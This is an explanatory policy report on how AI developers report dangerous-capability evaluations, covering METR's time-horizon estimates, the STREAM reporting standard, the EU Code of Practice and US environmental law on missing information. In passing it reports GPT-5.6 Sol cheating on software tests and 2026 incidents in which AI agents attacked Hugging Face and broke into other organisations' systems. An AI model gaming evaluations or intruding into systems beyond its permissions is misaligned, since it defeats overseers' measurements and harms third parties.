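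The horizon can also give a wrong impression of how well AI does ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. On these tasks, the length at which agents succeed half the time is well below even METR's lowest figure for Sol, although OpenAI had more capable models by then. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice.

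These objections are serious, but they mostly concern what people infer from the number. If METR published nothing, investors and officials would still have to judge what the models can do, and they would rely more on what developers told them. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox defends the chart as an imperfect measure that policymakers should still follow. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. METR releases its raw data and analysis code, and researchers have used its data to show how uncertain the horizons are.

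Publishing several figures also makes it harder to quote one of them out of context. Three specialist publications covered Sol without putting 270 hours in their headlines. Transformer's headline said that the testers could not measure the model, eWeek's was *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), and The Decoder's was *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Other journalists may be less careful, but this coverage suggests that readers can understand a failed measurement if the evaluator explains it.

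METR was also careful to publish Sol's three figures only in the post that explained them. Its policy is to publish a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind, and in early September the latest addition to its chart was still Mythos Preview, from May. A developer could likewise leave a doubtful estimate out of a system card's summary and include it in the detailed results. But a developer has a stronger motive than METR to publish only the lowest figure, so it should commit to a scoring method before the test and report how much the result changes under other methods.

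## A reporting standard that asks for a reason when an item is missing

METR did not have to explain why it had no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. A voluntary standard from August 2025 requires such explanations for some of the gaps in developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what an outsider needs to know to judge these tests. Its authors include staff of METR and of SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

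The standard covers benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and attack that the test concerns, and which scores would point to danger or safety |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, and how people or software graded the answers |
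| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, its safeguards and the methods for bringing out its full ability |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their margins of error and the results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it and whether anyone disagreed |

A grader gives each test one point, half a point or nothing on every criterion that applies. The grader scores the interpretation criteria once, for the whole report. The developer gets half a point for supplying everything in a stated minimum, and a full point for also supplying most or all of a list of further details. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it gets full marks throughout. They say many criteria need only a few sentences, and they provide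 a fill-in-the-blank template.

### When no people took the test

A model's score of 60% on a biology test is hard to interpret unless readers know how experts do on it. A developer that reports no such human baseline must explain why one "would not be appropriate/feasible". A brief reason earns half a point, and a full point requires supporting details, such as the sources the developer relied on or a rough estimate of the cost. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid reasons to be of two kinds. Either a baseline is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it is uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker models already far outperform experts.

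They give an invented example of each reason. In the first, a developer explains that its test covered knowledge under US export controls. To recruit participants, it would have had to exclude most foreigners, wait six to 12 months for official approval and pay for extra security. After taking legal advice, it decided the risk and cost were too high. In the second, the developer cites recent evaluations in which leading AI systems greatly surpassed human experts at the skill, so experts "no longer provide an informative comparison point".

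The first reason is useful because an export lawyer could check it. The lawyer might also ask why the developer hadn't applied for approval a year earlier. The second reason, like saturation, is itself a warning sign.

Cost alone would be a weaker excuse. Elsewhere, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical baseline study that pays 15 experts $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, or at most $24,000 in basic pay. Recruiting specialists and adapting the test would add to that, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it.

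The developer must also give readers something else to compare the score with, such as the scores of earlier models or a threshold set by experts. To earn half a point, the developer must provide this comparison and explain how it obtained any expert views. For a full point, it must also justify the comparison and describe its main uncertainties. In the paper's example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Comparisons with other models require fewer resources, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect. If a developer compares each model only with the last one, every step can look small while the absolute level becomes dangerous.

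The scoring can favour a developer that ran no human baseline, because it applies three criteria to a report with a baseline and only two to a report without one. A developer that tests 15 experts but gives only the minimum detail about the study gets 1.5 points out of three, while a developer that ran no baseline but documents its reason well gets two out of two. Some other missing checks require even less justification. A developer that never compared its automatic grader with human graders can get full marks on that criterion by briefly explaining why.

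### Details that only a third party sees

Some details of a biological test could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out without losing points if the developer shows them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's attestation in the report. The developer can also black out part of a passage. In a sample question about modifying a pathogen, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but state how many steps they removed and roughly how long the missing text was, so a reader can still tell how hard the question is.

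Attestation works less well if readers cannot tell where something is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. That freedom makes METR's conclusions more credible. But the published report leaves out some supporting context, and METR did not mark each omission. A regulator can also see information withheld from the public. The EU's code of practice, for example, requires developers to send full reports to the regulator.

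### What a good score leaves unchecked

STREAM is a standard for reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can comply with it even if the tests are "highly flawed". A report can also comply if its claim of impracticability is flawed. The grader checks that the developer gave a reason and supported it, but does not ask the lawyers whether approval takes a year or consider whether a cheaper study on less sensitive questions would have been enough. An outside expert can use the published details to do both, but the standard does not require anyone to do so.

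A larger gap is that no STREAM criterion requires a developer to explain why it never ran a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted at least ten biological and chemical evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A grader using STREAM could find many faults in Anthropic's evaluations but would have none from DeepSeek to grade.

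The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* is a broader project that treats gaps more neutrally. It presents published test results in a common format, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and treats each empty field as "a claim not made", not an error. This can reveal missing information across a whole industry, including at companies that would never fill in a template. But it does not require a reason, so a reader cannot tell whether the developer found the missing work impossible or merely inconvenient.

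### How three reports from 2025 scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were published before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to meet it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and met eight of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind met at most five of 19.

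Google DeepMind's report shows why a missing baseline matters. The company compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors Gemini. Google DeepMind could not have called a human comparison infeasible, because other researchers had published the scores before its report came out. It only needed to copy them into the report, where they had to appear because STREAM gives no credit for information in a different document.

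A detail about a test's format can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI was not concealing anything. But a reader of its report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

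All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. The developers gave no example questions, described elicitation incompletely and did not specify what results would have changed their conclusions. Secrecy may explain some of these omissions, and Reed and colleagues suggest redaction or attestation as a remedy. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also recommends publishing an example question with details such as the name of a virus removed.

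Reed and colleagues had all helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that other graders might reasonably disagree with some of their scores. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so typical reports from the industry would probably have scored lower. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the system cards of 2026.

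### Did the results support the safety claims?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a more basic criticism in 2025. He reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe enough. The companies usually did not explain why the models' results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

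Stein-Perlman's first example was o3. OpenAI had concluded that the model was close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, but not yet able to. It reported results from four biology tests. The first was nearly saturated, and OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly did not rule one out. OpenAI did not explain why it disagreed.

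OpenAI may still have been right. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and Hong and colleagues' later trial found no clear benefit to novices from AI. But OpenAI could not cite that trial in April 2025, and readers could not tell whether it was relying on this argument or another.

Stein-Perlman also suspected that the companies were underestimating their models' capabilities. Google DeepMind had at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. He wanted better elicitation but accepted that it would take substantial resources, whereas he thought companies should find it easy to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. A company can hardly call that explanation impracticable, since it must already have interpreted the results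 to decide whether to release the model.

Some readers who replied to him supported the criticism. One wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws, and that a tester who could not get it to do so lacked skill. Another asked who decides what counts as a good test. A third agreed that Anthropic should be more open about its reasoning but defended its very high thresholds for danger. He argued that tests at the time did not require a model to remember much or keep learning, so a high score was weak evidence of what it could do in practice. This is a fair reason not to panic at a high score, but tests that poor are also weak evidence that a model is safe.

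### How reporting has changed since

Developers now publish more. Stein-Perlman noted that Meta had said it tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but had not shared the results. In 2026, Meta published refusal rates and risk classifications for its Muse models. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* also examines Google DeepMind's separate report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against the company's safety framework. Reed and colleagues already had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed.

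OpenAI has become clearer about what some of its results mean, as in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.6 August Update* says OpenAI tests capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". STREAM requires this kind of detail, but "upper bound" is too strong. In the earlier o3 card, OpenAI correctly called its results a lower bound.

Outside evaluators also publish details that a developer might leave out. SecureBio has tested several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In one report on this testing, it corrected its comparison for questions that models refused to answer, because two earlier models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests.

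STREAM itself still seems to be at version 1, although McCaslin and colleagues expected to update it and thought extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends following STREAM in reports on the chemical and biological risks of models that a company uses internally. For tests of AI agents in general, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to separate guides, including one by METR.

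The standard's focus on benchmarks is becoming a problem as models saturate them. Anthropic now relies more on expert judgement, which STREAM covers only where a developer explains its overall conclusion. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice from people who have run them. It is hard to keep the comparison group away from AI, since so many search engines and websites now include it and participants can use a chatbot at home. They advise monitoring participants' devices and reporting how well the separation worked. A developer that ran no uplift study could cite this difficulty as its reason, but version 1 of the standard does not require it to give one.

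## The EU Code of Practice

STREAM has no criterion for a test that a developer never ran. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about omissions. A company that signs the code promises to estimate the risks of its most capable models, and may skip certain other steps only if it can justify doing so to a regulator.

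### A voluntary code backed by law

The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has put extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies can use it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

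A company that stays outside the code still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company must report its safety measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain why they are enough. It could do this by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta could still argue that nobody can reliably quantify risk, but it would have to explain to the AI Office what it does instead.

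With signatories, the AI Office focuses on whether they follow the code. Following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, while California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

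### A duty to estimate

Before a signatory releases a model, it has to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

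The code sets a fixed list of risks that signatories must assess, whereas California lets developers leave some out. As a signatory, OpenAI has to assess manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. A signatory also could not leave nuclear and radiological weapons outside its thresholds, as Meta did in 2026.

Under Measure 3.4, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each risk. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A company that has no valid way to calculate a percentage can therefore use words, but it can't leave the estimate out. Meta's 2025 claim would justify only a verbal estimate.

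Under the code, poor data is not a reason to stop assessing a risk. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, state that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They also state that companies should extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks.

The code makes other common excuses harder to use. A company that cannot test with classified material can use a proxy test, which the code lists among its methods. Under Appendix 3.4, a company that is short of time must still give testers long enough to design, run and analyse their tests competently, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A signatory that allowed only days, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2025, would need to explain why its case was unusual.

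The code is less clear about Anthropic's complaint that laboratory trials take too long. It lists uplift studies as one possible method and requires "state-of-the-art" testing, but does not specify when a company must run a two-month trial instead of a quicker test.

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

An estimate is useful for a release decision only if the company has said what it will accept. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also consider its tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so a company whose model passes the top tier must define a new one.

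A signatory may use other criteria when tiers do not suit a risk, but only if the risk is not one of the four the Code lists. Biological weapons and loss of control are on that list, so a signatory cannot claim that no measurable tier exists for them.

The EU Code of Practice would have made it somewhat harder for OpenAI to justify treating long-range autonomy as absent from GPT-5.3-Codex. The code requires a measurable tier for loss of control, and it lists the ability to operate autonomously as a possible source of systemic risk. But it does not require a tier for every such ability. OpenAI could have based its loss-of-control tiers on AI self-improvement, for which it did have a threshold, without setting any for autonomy.

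When a signatory compares a model with its tiers, it must add a safety margin. The margin has to reflect several sources of uncertainty, including later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a company sets a tier at 60% on a hacking test, and its model scores 50%. If better supporting software has raised the scores of earlier models by up to five points after release, the model is still below the tier. If it has raised them by up to 15 points, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier, even though its score is the same.

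Samwald and colleagues give no formula or minimum for the margin, so a company that wants to release a model can choose a small one. The company must still describe and justify the margin to the AI Office.

Measure 4.2 then allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A company that made no estimate would have no proper basis for finding the risks acceptable, and therefore none for releasing the model. But the company makes this finding itself, and the AI Office does not have to approve a model before it goes on sale.

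Competition between developers has already put pressure on this rule. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This warning is weaker than Measure 4.2, which has no such exception, and a competitor's recklessness does not make a company's own model any safer.

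### Models that are no more dangerous than an older one

Signatories can skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions under Appendix 2:

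- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks that are quick to run. The company may disregard negligible differences, and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and has no other reason to think that it is.

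The company has to explain in its report to the AI Office how the model meets these conditions. It can then skip outside evaluators, a public summary and some regular updates. It still needs a risk estimate, but it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that remains appropriate. If the reference model later turns out not to qualify, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

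Appendix 2 sets out a much better version of the reason OpenAI gave for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, because it requires a company to name an older model and show the scores. OpenAI would have struggled to use GPT-4o as the reference for cyber risk unless it could show that the coding gains it had advertised for GPT-4.1 did not matter.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the new model and the reference model can both score 98% on a saturated benchmark even if the new model is far more capable. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such a benchmark, but companies choose which ones to use. Second, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment. OpenAI's o3 is one of them, and Stein-Perlman thought its biology results seemed to point to a dangerous capability. The AI Office would have to argue that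 such results are reasonable grounds to reject o3 as a reference.

### The documented search for an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 contains the code's nearest equivalent to an impracticability claim. Signatories must test their models themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders test them. Apart from the exemption for similarly safe models, a company can go without outsiders only if it looked for them early and failed to appoint any. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a search through a public call for applications that stays open for 20 business days. The company must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

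If the search fails, the company must show in its report that it met the conditions, and it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This makes the claim easy to check, because the AI Office can ask when the search began, who applied and why the company turned them down. The office doesn't have to decide whether AI testing is a mature science. The list of accepted reasons doesn't include cost or a launch date. A search of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length takes eight weeks, so a company that releases a model every few weeks has to start looking for evaluators before the model is finished or keep some under contract.

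The duty to account for uncertainty is just as important. A well-explained gap can earn full marks under STREAM. Under the code, a good reason excuses the missing test, but the company must still allow for knowing less about its model.

A company could abuse the exemption by setting requirements that nobody meets. The code asks that evaluators have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, secure systems and an agreement to protect any confidential information they need. A strict reading of "secure systems" might exclude most small non-profits. In June 2026, the AI Office was still seeking advice on how independent and how qualified an evaluator should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Until it decides, companies have considerable freedom over whom they count as qualified.

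The table shows what a signatory can leave out and on what terms.

| Item | When a signatory may leave it out | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of probability and severity | Never | Not applicable, but it may use words instead of numbers |
| Measurable tiers | When they do not suit a risk outside the list of four | Set and justify other criteria |
| Outside evaluators | When the model is similarly safe or safer, or an early search failed | Justify this to the AI Office and, after a failed search, count the added uncertainty |
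| Public summary of the model report | When the model is similarly safe or safer, or publication is not necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Still give the AI Office the full report |

### Forecasts of the next tier

For every risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

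Such forecasts have a poor record, as the virology predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey showed. Under the code, a company can express its doubt as a wide range, but it cannot omit the forecast by arguing that this record makes forecasting impracticable. Even a bad forecast is useful to a regulator, who can later compare it with what happened and learn how much to trust the next one.

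A signatory may use combined forecasts, surveys and estimates that it produces with other developers. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed these pooled forecasts on 27 March 2026. Pooling can even out the errors of individual forecasters, and it helps small companies that have no forecasting staff. A company may also speak more frankly if nobody can trace a forecast date back to its own plans.

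But a pooled forecast can hide how soon the first company expects to reach a tier. Suppose five developers expect to reach the next cyber tier in 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. The median is 18 months, so a regulator who saw only that figure would expect the first such model a year too late. Measure 1.1 helps because it requires each company to estimate when it will itself have such a model. The company may take a pooled forecast into account, but nothing in the text allows it to submit the pooled figure in place of its own. A company that expects to be first should therefore say so, at least to the AI Office.

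The AI Office does not appear to have published a decision on pooled forecasts since that discussion. When the taskforce met again on 17 July, its safety discussion covered marginal-risk clauses and the monitoring of models after release, according to CADE. The AI Office can issue guidance at any time and must review the code at least every two years.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

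A signatory must give the AI Office its model report by the time it puts the model on the market. Measure 7.7 allows only the redactions that national security laws require. The report must contain the risk estimates, all relevant test results and a detailed justification for accepting the risk. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded contained a similar description.

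The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Samples let a regulator check the grading. For instance, someone reading GPT-5.6 Sol's raw answers might notice cheating that a table of scores would not show.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the risk estimates and test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the estimates.

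Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs to describe the results only in general terms, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the code does not require the company to describe and justify what it removed, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the company removed an estimate or never made one. The AI Office has the full report and can check.

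### The problem of vague labels

The code's main weakness is that a company can meet Measure 3.4 with a word that conveys very little. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" as an example of an estimate, so Meta's verdict of "moderate or lower" would probably be in an acceptable format.

Splitting the label into probability and impact helps only a little. Suppose two companies both describe a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact. One means a 5% chance per year of an attack that kills 100 people, which is an average of five deaths a year. The other means a 0.01% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000, which is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. The average death toll is 50 times higher for the first risk, but the AI Office would read the same words in both reports. It also could not add up the risks of several models, or notice that one company's "unlikely" had risen from 1% to 4% over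 a year.

Quantitative risk models often give very wide ranges when they reflect uncertainty honestly, so a company may reasonably describe a risk in words rather than numbers. But it can still define those words, for example by saying that "unlikely" means a 1% to 10% chance per year. This requires no new science, because the company is only reporting what its own experts meant.

The AI Office already has some grounds for demanding this. Measure 3.4 also requires "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and the code defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice among developers. As researchers improve methods such as SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, a bare label will become harder to defend as the product of a state-of-the-art method. A company must also justify, on request, its choice of any method it relies on to meet the code. It could answer that the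 code explicitly permits qualitative estimates and gives a one-word example. Both readings are plausible, and the AI Office could settle the matter with guidance that asks for definitions, without forcing anyone to calculate a probability.

In the meantime, a regulator can judge whether "moderate" fits by comparing it with the test results, the tiers and the safety margin in the rest of the report. Members of the public may see only the word and a general description, so the weakness affects them most.

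### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Unlike Meta's leadership or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the AI Office is an outside body that can reject a developer's reasoning. It can request documents, run its own tests, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

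Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and any level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what its testers did. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. If a company claimed that nobody could measure a capability, the Commission could therefore have its own testers try to measure it.

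In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial review of the evidence. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One group of requests covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. A company that had used no outside evaluators would presumably have had to explain why, so these requests are the first known occasion for checking a documented search for evaluators.

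The AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

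The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they had reported incidents but that she still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Even an unredacted report to the regulator can contain only what the company has found out.

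*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions also covered how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Uuk also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complaining that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

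As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules or opened formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. In the questions made public so far, the AI Office has not challenged a developer for leaving out a risk estimate or giving one that is too vague, so it is not yet known whether it will accept "moderate" as an answer.

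## US environmental law on information that cannot be obtained

The AI Office has yet to rule publicly on a missing or vague risk estimate. US courts have reviewed similar gaps in government agencies' environmental reports for more than 40 years. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it carries out or approves a project with significant environmental effects. The statement describes the foreseeable damage and the alternatives. The Act does not forbid harmful projects, so an agency can build a dam that it finds will destroy a fishery, as long as it has studied the harm and published its findings.

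Agencies often lack some of the information they need. The Council on Environmental Quality, an office that advises the president, wrote a binding rule for these cases in 1978 and replaced much of it in 1986. The 1986 version stayed in force, with small changes, until 2025.

### Obtain the information or evaluate the harm without it

The rule was 40 CFR 1502.22, later renumbered 1502.21. It applied when an agency was assessing significant, reasonably foreseeable harm and lacked relevant information. The agency always had to disclose the gap. If the information was "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and the cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the impact statement had to contain four things:

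1. a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable
2. an explanation of why it mattered for judging the harm
3. a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, based on "theoretical approaches or research methods generally accepted in the scientific community".

The fourth item was the most demanding because it required an agency to evaluate the harm even when it had a valid reason for lacking the information. The agency could use a less direct method. If it could not measure how a new chemical would affect the fish in a river, for example, it might rely on laboratory tests of similar chemicals.

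In its notice of the final rule, the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) explained when an agency could leave out information because the means of getting it were unknown or the costs were too high. The means are unknown if adequate scientific knowledge, expertise, techniques or equipment do not exist. Costs include money, staff time and delay, and an agency should judge them in light of its overall programme. The council did not intend agencies to weigh the cost of a study against the severity of the harm. An agency therefore could not skip an affordable study because the harm was too small to justify it, but it also did not have to spend more because the possible harm was catastrophic.

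The council chose the word "exorbitant" deliberately. In 1985 it had proposed that an agency make only "reasonable efforts" to find information that was, "in its judgment", important. Commenters objected that agencies had already been reluctant to look, and the council dropped both phrases. In 2020 it relaxed the standard from "exorbitant" to "unreasonable". Agencies could also define cost broadly. The Interior Department's rule, *Incomplete or unavailable information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, counted social costs, opportunity costs and meeting legal duties late.

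An agency had to consider "reasonably foreseeable" harm, which the rule defined to include catastrophic consequences with a low probability, if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not "pure conjecture". The analysis also had to stay within the "rule of reason", which courts had developed to keep impact statements sensible. A court said in 1973 that an agency need not foresee the unforeseeable, but it cannot avoid writing a statement because doing so requires some forecasting. The agency had to report responsible opposing views as well as its own. It did not have to give a probability, though the council encouraged it to do so when the figure was fairly reliable.

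No AI law contains this rule, but it shows what a fuller explanation of a missing capability estimate would involve. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the environmental rule, it would first have to decide whether an estimate was essential to the choice between releasing the model, delaying it and adding internal safeguards. It probably was, because OpenAI read its own framework as making the safeguards depend on that capability. OpenAI would then have to produce the estimate unless the cost, including any delay, was exorbitant for a company with its research budget. If nobody knew how to measure the capability, OpenAI would have to say so, as it did, and explain why the capability mattered. It would also have to summarise the evidence on both sides, including the government testers' observation that the model was still producing new findings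 after tens of hours, and use that evidence to evaluate the possible harm. It could not treat the capability as absent just because it had no evidence of it.

### Worst-case analysis and its repeal

The 1978 version of the rule was stricter for agencies that could not get the information. They had to weigh the need for a project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If they went ahead, they had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. In 1983 the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to interpret this duty, according to *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*. The court found that the duty applied to a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, where a supertanker might spill its oil into a large estuary.

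Nicholas Yost, the council's general counsel when it wrote the rule, defended it against an early attempt to weaken it. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) argued that the rule applied only in "rare but important circumstances", when an agency wanted to do something that might cause severe harm and did not know its effects. The rule also gave agencies a reason to look for information, because otherwise they had to publish an alarming scenario about their own project.

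Yost opposed the council's proposal to require the analysis only above some minimum probability. Other critics said this would weaken the study of unlikely but severe harm, and the council withdrew the proposal in 1984. The next year it proposed to abolish the duty. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) was concerned that the duty had led courts to demand more of agencies than the rule of reason allowed. In the final notice of 1986, it called worst-case analysis "unproductive and ineffective" and said it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", but did not claim that such an analysis was impossible.

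The council's concern was reasonable, because a worst case has no natural limit. Anyone can make an imagined oil spill worse by adding a hurricane or a second tanker. Requiring credible evidence limits this speculation, but it can also exclude harms that nobody has studied. An agency that would rather not know about a harm then has less reason to pay for the first study of it.

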